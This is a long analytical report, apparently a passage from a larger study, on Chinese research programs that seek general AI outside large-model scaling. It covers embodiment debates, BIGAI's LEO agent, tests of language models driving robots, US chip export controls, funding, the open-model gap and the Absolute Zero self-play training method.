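Aircraft do have wings, though, and the Wrights learned about steering by watching birds. Artificial neural networks also began as a simplified imitation of the brain, so the disagreement is about which of its other features matter. Researchers can test this by adding or removing one feature at a time, as SpikingBrain's developers did. Adding spikes to their small model slightly lowered its general-knowledge score, from 61.8 to 61.2. Spikes may still matter for energy use, or for abilities that the test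 doesn't measure.

The evolutionary argument also gives little support to the idea of intelligence without scale. The human brain uses little energy and learns from little text, but it has at least 100 trillion connections, compared with trillions of parameters in the largest language models. A connection isn't the same as a parameter, but the brain is still a large network.

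## Does general intelligence need a body?

The human brain, the model for brain-inspired AI, develops in a body that touches things, moves and gets hungry. Many Chinese AI scientists conclude that a machine needs a body too, but they disagree about how much. Some think no system can become generally intelligent without a physical body. Others think that a system must act on its surroundings and learn from the results, but that the surroundings can be simulated. A weaker view is that a body only speeds up learning, so a system could in principle get the same knowledge from text, pictures and video.

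If a body is helpful but not necessary for general intelligence, a developer with enough data can do without one, and scaling may still work. But if a physical body is necessary, BIGAI's virtual child, Tong Tong, has the same problem as a language model, because it lacks one too.

### What the scientists have said

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements on this question from leading Chinese scientists. Among them, Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who headed the academic committee of Zhang Bo's institute, most clearly called for a physical body. In August 2023 he said that future general AI would need embodied entities that interact with the physical world.

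Tang Jie argues that human-level AI requires models to be "embodied in the world", according to the January 2025 study by Hannas and colleagues. It is unclear from this phrase whether a virtual world would be enough.

In June 2025, Zhang Bo wrote in the overseas edition of *People's Daily* that people learn and make decisions "through interaction with the physical environment", and that embodied intelligence would raise AI to general AI. In their 2020 review, however, Zhang and colleagues used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, as their example of learning by interaction. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any physical interaction.

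Song-Chun Zhu's work fits the view that simulated interaction is enough, since Tong Tong has learned in a virtual world. Zhu also co-wrote *An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World* (Huang, Yong et al., 2023), which argues that models' poor understanding of three-dimensional surroundings keeps them from "approaching general intelligence".

Huang Tiejun's statements are harder to reconcile. Embodied models are only one of his three paths to general AI, which suggests that a system could reach it without a body. But he also considers it necessary to "obtain and process multiple sensory information in real time", which a model trained only on stored data doesn't do.

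Xu Bo and Muming Poo are closest to the view that a body speeds learning, since they expect embodiment to help language models progress. Poo went a little further in February 2025, saying that software can "truly interact with the environment" only as part of a physical system. He added that a language model can serve as the robot's brain, so he wants to give large models bodies rather than replace them.

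Wang Yequan of BAAI and Sun Aixin of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore write that embodiment is either an essential path to general AI or should be part of its definition. Putting it in the definition would settle the question without evidence, because a bodiless system would not count as general AI even if it could do everything a human mind can do.

### Can words have meaning without experience?

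The main argument for embodiment concerns grounding, the connection between words and the world. It has four premises:

1. A symbol such as the word "dog" means nothing by itself.
2. A system understands the word only if the system itself connects it to dogs. A programmer or reader can't do this for it.
3. A system can make this connection only through its senses, and for some concepts it also has to act.
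4. A language model has no senses and doesn't act.

It follows that a language model doesn't understand its words. To conclude that it can't become generally intelligent, one also has to assume that a system without such understanding will fail at things people can do.

Zhang and colleagues' example of "eating" and "sleeping" applies to the third premise, since they think people learn such concepts only from personal experience. Pictures of a meal show food going into a mouth but don't convey hunger, taste or the feeling of being full.

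This example doesn't show that a machine needs a robot body, because robots don't eat. A robot could learn to look for a charger when its battery runs low, which plays a role similar to hunger. If a similar role is enough for understanding, then the number that represents satiety in BIGAI's agent design might also be enough, and so might millions of written descriptions of hunger and meals. If understanding requires real hunger, then no robot can understand the word, however good its hands and cameras are.

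The fourth premise no longer holds for the leading models, which process pictures as well as text and can act by running programs and observing the results. They mostly lack touch, bodily needs and continuous experience of one place.

The argument is also a problem for BIGAI. Its researchers compared language models to Putnam's brain in a vat, but the comparison fits Tong Tong at least as well, because the kitchen she perceives consists of computer graphics and rules that programmers wrote. If the brain's word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats, Tong Tong's word "cup" doesn't refer to real cups either. BIGAI could reply that its agent would gain the missing connection when it moved into a robot, but a language model could gain it in the same way.

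People with very limited movement are also evidence against the strictest view. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles from early in life, generally develop normal intelligence even if they never walk. So general intelligence doesn't require walking or skillful hands. But these children can see, hear and feel, and they can get other people to do things and watch what happens. Their example therefore doesn't show whether a mind could develop with no senses and no influence on its surroundings.

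### Causes and common sense

Another argument is that a system has to intervene to learn what causes what. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a cook turns on both the lamp and the radio every morning. An observer who only watches the kitchen will find that the lamp is on 95% of the time when the radio is on. An agent that turns on the radio at random times will find the lamp on only as often as usual, say 30% of the time. In the notation of causal research,

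$$P(\text{lamp} \mid \text{radio}) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{lamp} \mid do(\text{radio})) = 0.30$$

where $do$ means that somebody has set the radio deliberately. The difference shows that the radio doesn't control the lamp.

Intervening clearly helps, but a program doesn't need a physical body to do it. It can change something in a simulation or a piece of software, or ask a person to turn on the radio. One example is Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, released in September 2025. According to a *Shanghai Observer* article on world models (August 2026), it learned mainly from data on the video game *Minecraft*. It built a model that predicts the results of actions, then practiced using those predictions and learned to collect diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. The argument from causes therefore supports interaction, including simulated interaction, much more than it supports robots.

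The third argument is that common sense is mostly physical and social, and that people seldom write down what everybody knows. In a June 2026 interview with the *China Securities Journal*, BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, gave the example of a cup falling off a table. People see at a glance what will happen, he said, but AI can't yet manage the whole process of perceiving the cup, understanding the situation, deciding what to do and acting. He added that a language model may answer *gaokao* physics questions correctly without understanding how things interact in the real world.

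But text does contain a lot of physical common sense. The *Shanghai Observer* article uses a similar example, a falling glass, and acknowledges that ChatGPT can explain how the glass falls and why it may break. A three-year-old knows only that it will break and spill the water. The article's better evidence is about how well models use such knowledge. In a 2024 study, researchers trained a language model on taxi journeys in New York. The model could give sensible routes between two places but did very badly when it had to take detours, which suggests that it hadn't learned an accurate map of the city. However, it had learned only from journeys, and the leading models have much more varied training.

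Video and demonstrations can also replace more of the senses than experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of difficult robot tasks says he had thought a robot would need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence trained robots to do both using only cameras. However, people first had to guide the robots through each task hundreds of times, so their training still included a lot of physical interaction.

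### BIGAI's agent in three-dimensional scenes

BIGAI tested combining language and action in LEO, an agent that Huang and colleagues described in a 2024 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. LEO receives text, a first-person picture and a three-dimensional scan divided into objects. It can answer questions about a room, plan a task, look for an object and move things with a simulated robot arm.

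LEO is built on a language model, Vicuna-7B. The researchers turned pictures, objects and movements into tokens, using codes for the movements that the model rarely used for text. LEO predicts its next movement the same way it predicts the next word. The researchers left Vicuna's parameters unchanged and trained about 142 million others on roughly 1.5 million examples, many of which were written with ChatGPT's help.

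LEO described three-dimensional scenes and answered questions about them better than earlier programs did. On one set of questions, its answers exactly matched a reference answer 24.5% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the best earlier program. The results for the robot arm were mixed. The table compares LEO's success scores, out of 100, with those of the best of three other programs on each test.

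| Task | LEO, familiar objects or colors | Best other program | LEO, new objects or colors | Best other program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating piles | 98.8 | 98.0 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Packing objects | 76.6 | 96.2 | 79.8 | 71.9 |
| Putting blocks in bowls | 86.2 | 100 | 35.2 | 45.8 |

LEO found a named object in a simulated building 23.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for another program. But LEO took more direct routes, and its success rate was the same in buildings from a collection it hadn't trained on.

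In most tests, training LEO to act did not make it better at answering questions about its surroundings, though it should have if acting improves understanding. When the researchers added movement and navigation to the training, accuracy on questions that depend on where the agent is standing fell from 50.0% to 46.2%, and the score for planning fell from 81.1 to 77.2. Scores on one other set of questions improved slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting movements may be too different from producing language, or that the training contained too many movement examples. LEO learned by copying recorded actions, not by trying things out, so these results are only weak evidence against learning through interaction.

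LEO also made things up, even with three-dimensional input. It tended to answer yes when asked whether a room contained a particular object. In one test, only 34% of its answers to such questions were right, but this rose to 85% after the researchers added more training questions about objects that weren't there.

LEO, a BIGAI agent whose paper Zhu co-wrote, also improved with scale, following the kind of scaling law that Zhu's critics rely on. Its loss on test examples fell steadily as the researchers added data, and it was much lower with the 7-billion-parameter model than with one of 1.3 billion. Going to 13 billion helped less, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that larger models need more data.

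### General models in robot bodies

Huang and colleagues listed poor generalization to new scenes among LEO's limits, and Chinese developers still reported the same problem in robots in 2026. Wang Zhongyuan said in June that robots could do certain tasks well on a workbench or production line but couldn't adapt to others. He blamed a severe shortage of data from the physical world, and said simulations can never fully replace it because people don't know all the physical rules they would have to program. In August, Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, called insufficient generalization the biggest bottleneck in embodied AI.

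Some of the fastest progress since then has come from general models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that people tried the model on robots because of its skill at three-dimensional design. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The painting was very good after five attempts.

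More systematic tests followed. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials on 42 robot tasks, without special training for them. None of the 40 publicly listed robot-control programs had done as well, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88%. In November, the robotics company XDOF tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra 30 times on each of 16 tasks with real two-armed robots. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

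*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the test most relevant to whether general intelligence needs a body. Models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal each time, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

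These results are strong evidence that a system doesn't have to develop in a robot body to control one. They don't rule out that it needs some physical experience, because OpenAI may have included robot data in the model's general training, and Artificial Analysis let the models practice. The failures with dishes and laundry also fit the view that some physical skills are hard to learn from text and pictures.

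How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how developers connect the two. In tests in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports a similar division. GPT-6 Astra followed route instructions successfully 92% of the time, but had trouble coordinating fingers around an object. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot-control systems, but notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

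*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, suggests that a robot may become one more tool for a language-model agent, like any other device connected to the internet. The mind would then come first and the body later, the reverse of the order the embodiment argument assumes.

### Why embodiment and scaling now go together

Chinese embodied AI increasingly combines robots with large models. In November 2023, China's industry ministry called for humanoid robot "brains" based on large models. Beijing's municipal plan of February 2025 includes a large model for the robot brain, 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). The robot maker UBTECH has built some of DeepSeek-R1's technology into the system that coordinates its humanoids. The Shanghai company AgiBot uses more than 100 human-operated robots to collect training data, and a state-backed center there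 planned to gather 10 million entries of physical data by the end of 2025.

BAAI is also building a large model to solve generalization. Its Physis-v0.1, released in June 2026, compresses video, three-dimensional scans and force measurements into one description of a physical situation and predicts what will happen next. Wang Zhongyuan describes this as moving from predicting the next token to predicting the next physical state. He hopes large numbers of robots will one day supply data, as the internet did for language models. The program uses different data from language models but still relies on the idea that enough data and prediction will produce general abilities.

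Beijing's Haidian district published a three-year plan for embodied AI in April 2024. The district opened an industrial park for the field in February 2025 and has 297 companies working in it. The plan defines embodiment as a machine's ability to interact in real time with a physical or virtual environment. This definition covers both Tong Tong and a language-model agent that operates a computer. If general AI needs embodiment in this sense, products that ordinary language-model companies already sell may meet the requirement.

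General AI is only one reason for this support. According to MERICS (2026), a German research institute on China, Chinese policymakers see benefits that include economic growth, greater economic and military power and, "possibly", general AI. It also cites the country's labor shortage. A city can therefore have good reasons to pay for factory robots even if embodiment contributes nothing to general intelligence.

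In their study, Hannas and colleagues treat embodied AI as a serious Chinese route to general AI. They argue that language models learn from people's imperfect descriptions of the world, while human intelligence comes from the interaction of brain, body and surroundings. In theory, an embodied agent should make up fewer facts, because contact with the world corrects its errors, and should learn social and emotional skills from being with people. It can draw data from the whole environment it moves in, and each new skill lets it gather more. Networked robots could also share what they learn instantly, which people can't do. They recommend that the United States consider approaches beyond larger language models and monitor China's progress more closely.

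The evidence in the study consists mainly of scientists' statements, government plans and a growing number of Chinese papers, with Tsinghua contributing the most. It shows that embodiment has strong support in China but not that it leads to general intelligence. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that embodiment won't do so automatically, and that the research may only produce more useful robots. Many of the projects they describe also use large models as robot brains, so if one succeeded, it would be hard to tell how much the body had contributed. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without experience of acting, using equal amounts of data and compute, and test both on tasks that don't involve a robot. BIGAI's experiment with LEO came close, but it didn't keep the amount of training data equal.

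## Are these programs a way around the American lead in compute?

In October 2022 the American government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and the equipment for making them. China therefore has an obvious reason to want AI that needs few advanced chips. If BIGAI's agents or a spiking network could reach general intelligence with a small fraction of the usual compute, the controls would be much less effective. This possible benefit doesn't establish that the programs were meant to get around the controls.

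Hannas and colleagues come close to this reading in their January 2025 study, but they worry mainly about American dependence on language models. They write that people usually describe the race to general AI as a competition for data, chips, talent and energy, and they call it "dangerously misleading" to assume both countries are competing in the same arena. They argue that American companies have committed so heavily to language models that they would have little to fall back on if the models stalled. China, which already has state-backed alternatives under way, could then have a first-mover advantage. This argument would hold even if the alternatives needed as many chips as language models do.

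Hannas and colleagues think a strategic Chinese investment in routes to general AI other than scaling large models may repeat the country's success with solar panels. Early this century the Chinese government decided to lead the world in solar panels, and the investment that followed brought innovation and economies of scale. China now makes at least 75% of the world's panels.

But solar panels were already known to work, and the problem was making them cheaply. Nobody knows whether a value-driven agent can become generally intelligent. China also came to dominate the solar market by producing an existing technology on an enormous scale, which is closer to what its language-model companies are doing than to what BIGAI is doing.

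The study's evidence consists of scientists' statements, government plans and the 24 selected papers. It shows that China is pursuing more than one path to general AI, but it includes no estimate of how much compute the alternatives to scaling large models would need. One of the papers describes Taichi, a chip from Tsinghua that computes with light and performs 160 trillion operations per second for each watt. It was demonstrated on small problems, such as recognizing handwritten characters.

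### What the proponents say about chips

Zhu's best-known statement on the subject is a speech he gave at a Peking University business forum on January 11, 2025. According to a Chinese news report that CSET translated, he said that the race to general AI is also a struggle for global confidence and control of the narrative. He described an American narrative in which big data, compute and chips are barriers that no other country can overcome. In his account, companies elsewhere lose heart because of this narrative and invest cautiously, while capital flows to the United States and pays for more research there, helping to widen the American lead.

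He called it a misconception that general AI is simply big data, big compute and large models, because this leaves out better algorithms, better data and the search for practical uses. His advice to China was "you do you, and I'll do me", CSET's version of a maxim associated with Mao Zedong's guerrilla warfare. He also considered China's large population an advantage because it supplies massive amounts of training data, even though he advocates small data.

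Zhu may be right that the narrative attracts money to American companies, but this doesn't show that compute matters less than those companies think. Investors could believe in large models partly because the models kept improving.

In July 2026 晓静 asked Zhu whether chips and compute were the main bottleneck for Chinese AI. He answered that chips certainly matter and that China must build hardware and software it controls, but that not every problem is caused by a shortage of graphics cards. He said compute is valuable only when combined with the right architecture, clear tasks and real demand, and that a country that buys chips and builds data centers without these may waste its money.

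Zhu doesn't present his approach as a way of doing without chips. In a speech that week as head of BIGAI, he sounded more worried about supply and compared the strategic role of chips to that of oil in the industrial age. He also said that in June the American government had made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, and concluded that China needs a complete set of its own hardware and software.

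Zhu has even started a chip company, Tongxin (通芯智能), which BIGAI incubated, according to 网易's *龙芯、海光老兵集结，通研院孵化的AGI芯片公司浮出水面！半年连融数亿元* (2026), a promotional article about the company. Tongxin was founded in April 2026 and raised several hundred million yuan in about half a year, mostly to design a chip that it has yet to produce.

The case for the chip is that an agent like BIGAI's has to look up relations between objects, follow branching plans and compare possible futures. These calculations are irregular, so parts of a graphics processor may sit idle waiting for data. Tongxin wants the chip to recalculate only what has changed, for example when a guest changes seats while a robot is bringing them a glass of water. The planned "AGI Core" would do this work alongside two conventional units that run today's neural networks.

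If Tongxin is right, BIGAI's design may need different chips rather than fewer. That could make China less dependent on Nvidia's products, but the new chips would still need a manufacturer, and the American controls also cover manufacturing equipment.

Zhang Bo addressed the shortage more directly in 2024, when he spoke to the broadcaster CGTN about how China could advance AI with limited compute. Du Junzhi, who wrote the script, introduced the subject with the four ingredients of third-generation AI. Under this scheme, more knowledge could make up for scarce compute. For example, a program that starts with the rule that people can't walk through walls doesn't have to learn it from thousands of hours of video. But compute is still one of the four ingredients, and the Tsinghua group's best-known results are about resisting attacks rather than saving compute.

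Other skeptics of large models also want more Chinese compute. Li Guojie, a senior computer scientist, doubts that the Transformer alone can produce real general AI, according to the business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 (2026). But he says the current priorities are trustworthy AI and an entirely domestic supply of compute.

### Did the chip controls change anything?

Tsinghua researchers were discussing a third generation of AI from 2014, Zhu published his program in 2017, and BIGAI opened in 2020. The American export controls on chips of October 2022 therefore can't be the reason these programs exist.

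An earlier stage of the conflict over chips could have influenced these programs. Zhu dates the conflict to the trade war that began in 2018. By his dating, Tsinghua's AI institute, its public announcement of the third generation and BIGAI all came after the conflict began. The ideas are older, though, since Zhu had given up on big data by 2010.

The later effects of the controls are harder to identify because ChatGPT appeared only a month after them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the two events as a double shock to Chinese developers. Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening in China and how its developers could compete with the United States. Anything Chinese governments did for AI in 2023 could have been a response to either event.

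The programs' aims hardly changed after October 2022. BIGAI still wants an agent that sets its own tasks and learns from few examples, and Tsinghua's group still wants to add knowledge to data. Funding may have increased, but no published budget for either program shows a jump after that date.

The clearest change is in how Zhu justifies his work. In 2020 he and his co-authors defended "small data, big task" by describing what people understand about a scene beyond what its pixels show. By 2025 he was also defending it as part of China's technological self-reliance. A scientist who had wanted support for the same research for years would naturally point out that it had become more useful to the state. His argument could still be right, but the change in justification is no evidence that the method needs less compute than it did before.

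### What the state supports

Official support for other routes to general AI exists but is often vague. Items 7 to 11 of Beijing's May 2023 measures concern technology. The first four cover algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware for large models. In item 11, Beijing calls for "exploring new paths" to general AI, naming autonomous decision-making, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. It also calls for a unified theoretical framework, testing standards and programming languages. BIGAI works on all three, with CUV, the Tong Test and TongPL respectively.

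In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a senior science official, said that China must explore general AI in multiple ways, including embodied intelligence, groups of cooperating agents and combinations of people and machines. He was not turning away from large models. A Chinese newspaper reporting his remarks said in its headline that large models had pushed AI into a new stage. The National Natural Science Foundation also invites work on several approaches in its 2025 research guide, including agents that learn by exploring their surroundings.

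None of these documents specifies how much money each path should get. Public figures suggest that most of the money goes to general AI infrastructure, which large-model companies are best placed to use. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan and city vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of what a company pays to rent compute for training models. The table compares such figures with those for the alternatives, converted at the same exchange rate.

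| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding for Zhu, according to people close to him | Several hundred million dollars in five years | Mainly BIGAI's approach |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences park in Shanghai | $1.5 billion | Brain-inspired AI |
| National AI fund | $8.2 billion | AI industry in general |
| Hangzhou's compute vouchers | $1.4 billion in four years | Renting compute |
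| Bank of China plan | $137 billion | All parts of the AI industry, including chips |
| Alibaba's plan of February 2025 | $52 billion in three years | Cloud computing and AI infrastructure |

Alibaba alone planned to spend roughly a hundred times as much per year as Zhu reportedly received. However, these figures cover different periods and purposes, and much of Alibaba's money pays for ordinary cloud services.

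Local governments have responded to scarce compute with vouchers that help companies pay for more of it. Beijing, for example, refunds 40% of the cost if the chips are Chinese and 30% if they are foreign. A Global Times commentary from November 2026 likewise describes China's answer to tighter American limits as making chips and the software that lets large models run well on them. American Affairs concludes that the central government is supporting several approaches at once and hasn't decided on any single one.

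### The experiment in Wuhan

The largest practical test of an alternative to scaling may be in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in the same high-tech zone.

The Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's administration announced a general AI platform in May 2021, well before the chip controls. It provides AI services to local companies, and its main product is the institute's large model, Zidong Taichu. The developers call this a base for general AI built entirely from domestic hardware and software.

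Peking University set up the other project, an AI institute with Zhu as chief scientist, in November 2022. The institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that BIGAI's Chen Shuo says will contain millions of people. Officials could use it to test policies, get early warnings of trouble and monitor how people move around the city. Version 1.0 was running by October 2024. Hannas, Chang and Chou expect the simulator's agents to become more general by learning from a real city's data, and they see Wuhan as a trial for the whole country.

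So far, the evidence for that expectation is mainly the developers' stated intentions. A simulator can help officials plan bus routes without its agents becoming any more intelligent. There is also no sign that simulation saves compute, and a detailed simulation of millions of people could need a great deal of it.

Wuhan has plenty of compute by Chinese standards. The center that hosts Zidong Taichu grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). Forecasts put the whole city at 30,000 petaflops in 2025, which Hannas, Chang and Chou call the highest concentration in any Chinese city. If these figures refer to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the center's peak capacity equals that of about 400 Nvidia H100 chips, and the city's forecast capacity equals that of about 30,000. The American company xAI started its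 first large data center in 2024 with 100,000 H100s.

### Who has narrowed the gap?

Chinese models are close behind American ones despite the difference in compute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed models available to the public. For each open model, it identified when a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

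Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The gap was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot released Kimi's parameters. Customers had been able to use the model through Moonshot's service since October 23.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average for 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares models on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Some open models are therefore probably better at familiar tests than at new problems. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. OpenAI's October mathematics results, for example, came from an unreleased model.

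A lead of three months, or even ten, is small, but the alternative programs aren't the reason. China's best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came from scaling, the approach that Zhu says cannot lead to general AI. It has three trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

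Kimi K3.1 Pro is also fairly cheap to use. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. This is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on a different index to Kimi's 55. Prices reflect profit margins as well as costs, so this doesn't mean that Kimi needs half the compute.

Much of the compute that Chinese companies have saved comes from changes to large language models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, listed several in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. Many models now use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that skips many of the comparisons between tokens, and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) adopted it. Moonshot combined standard attention with linear attention. Essentially the same combination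 made SpikingBrain, China's best-known brain-inspired language model, fast on long texts, so its most useful saving is one that Moonshot, an ordinary model company, also uses.

### Has any alternative program done more with less?

No alternative program has yet matched a leading model with less compute. BIGAI's puzzle solver learns from very little data, but only on narrow problems for which its designers chose the types of rule. BIGAI hasn't published Tong Tong's compute requirements or a comparison with language-model agents. Tianjic saves energy on small networks. SpikingBrain scored slightly below the ordinary model its developers built it from.

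SpikingBrain is still relevant to the chip controls because Pan and colleagues trained it on hundreds of C550 graphics processors from the Chinese company MetaX. Training ran stably for weeks, and the smaller model used 23.4% of the chips' theoretical capacity. Meta had reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model on Nvidia chips, though the models are too different for a close comparison. This was an achievement for Chinese hardware, but the spikes contributed little to it because those processors can't exploit them.

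Zhejiang's Darwin Monkey goes further by using domestic chips designed for spiking neural networks. It could one day run models efficiently without Nvidia chips, but the university's announcement included no comparison with graphics processors.

Even a large saving might not remove the American advantage. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that American laboratories have five times as much compute as Chinese ones, and a Chinese group finds a method that needs only a fifth as much. The two sides are then level, but only until the Americans adopt the method. If $C$ is each side's compute and $g$ is how many times more the new method gets out of it, the ratio becomes

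$$\frac{g\,C_{\text{US}}}{g\,C_{\text{China}}} = \frac{C_{\text{US}}}{C_{\text{China}}} = 5$$

and the old lead is back. Copying would be easy if the method was public, and these groups publish a lot. He and colleagues' formulas, TongSim's code and the SpikingBrain papers are all available to American researchers.

The advantage could last if Chinese groups kept the decisive step secret, or if the method depended on special chips that only China produces. It could also last if American companies were too attached to language models to change course, as Hannas and colleagues fear. Or general intelligence might need so little compute that both countries have more than enough, in which case additional chips would let the Americans run more copies but not better ones. BIGAI's crow is an argument for this last possibility, because its brain is tiny and uses very little power. But a crow can't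 do most of what human minds can do, and its brain took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

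## How did the programs change after ChatGPT and DeepSeek?

Researchers in all three groups of programs now work with large models, even where their leaders doubt that such models can become general AI. Their daily work has changed much more than their theories. Zhang Bo has conceded the most, while Song-Chun Zhu makes essentially the same case against scaling as he did before ChatGPT, with an economic argument added.

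| | Before November 2022 | After ChatGPT | After DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGAI | Theory of agents that learn from few examples | Criticism of language models; LEO, an agent built on one | Absolute Zero; household tests of other developers' models | Tong Tong 3.0; mathematical version of CUV; Zhu's speech on the AI bubble |
| Tsinghua's third-generation group | Defenses against altered pictures; plan to join knowledge and data | Zhang calls ChatGPT a step toward general AI; former students start a video-model company | Video models adapted to robots | Zhang says large models already join knowledge and data |
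| Brain-inspired groups | Spiking chips, with large models as separate projects | Richer neurons; early spiking language models | SpikingBrain | SpikingBrain2.0; a large model of brain recordings |

### Language models inside BIGAI

In 2020 Zhu and his co-authors looked for common sense in physics, causes and intentions rather than in text. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, BIGAI researchers had criticized language models in *Brain in a Vat* and had also used one as the basis for LEO. It isn't clear how much Tong Tong relies on a language model to converse.

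This is all consistent with the CUV framework, in which any trainable function can serve as a skill. A language model could generate the agent's speech while the agent's values determine its tasks. But a language model is trained on trillions of tokens, so an agent that contains one is no longer a small-data system. Including one also makes it harder to tell whether a good result comes from BIGAI's architecture or from the language model.

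### Absolute Zero

BIGAI's most notable work on language models since DeepSeek is a joint project with Tsinghua and Pennsylvania State University. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on problems that it set itself. Two of the eleven authors work at BIGAI. One of them, Zilong Zheng, had co-written the 2023 study that found GPT-4 weak at deduction, induction and abduction with unfamiliar symbols. Absolute Zero trains a model in exactly those three kinds of reasoning. (Neither Song-Chun Zhu nor Zhang Bo is an author.)

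Absolute Zero extends the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which worked out its own solutions to problems that people had collected. In Absolute Zero, the model also writes the problems, each made up of a short computer program, an input and the output. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, for example, the input 4 gives the output 11. In deduction, the model gets the program and the 4 and must predict the 11. In abduction, it gets the program and the 11 and must find an input that produces it. In induction, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description and must write the program.

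For deduction and abduction, training repeats the following steps:

1. The model looks at a few earlier problems and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different.
2. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the program. The system discards it if it crashes, uses certain risky software packages, or gives different results in two runs. Otherwise Python's output becomes the correct answer.
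3. The model tries the problem several times, and its success rate determines the reward for having written it.
4. The model also earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. It loses 0.5 for a wrong one and 1 for an answer in the wrong format.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to get better at both writing and solving problems.

For induction problems, the model reuses a program from the collection and writes new inputs for it. The researchers supplied only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

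If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for writing a problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1\\ 1-\bar{r} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the model always or never solves gets no reward, because the model can't learn from it. A problem that it solves in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75. Zhao and colleagues write that moderately difficult problems get the most reward, but their formula gives the most to the hardest problems that the model solves at least once.

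The table compares the results with those of the strongest earlier models of the same size. All of them started from some version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Starting version | Problems collected for this training | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | General | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| No further training | Coder | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
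| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | Instruction-trained | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | Coder | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero's most impressive result is a gain of 15.2 points in mathematics by a model that practiced only on programs. Its lead in the overall average is less secure because it depends on which version of the model training started from. Among models that started from the general version, Open-Reasoner-Zero did better than Absolute Zero. PRIME-Zero was also well ahead in mathematics, its specialty.

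#### Small data or scaling?

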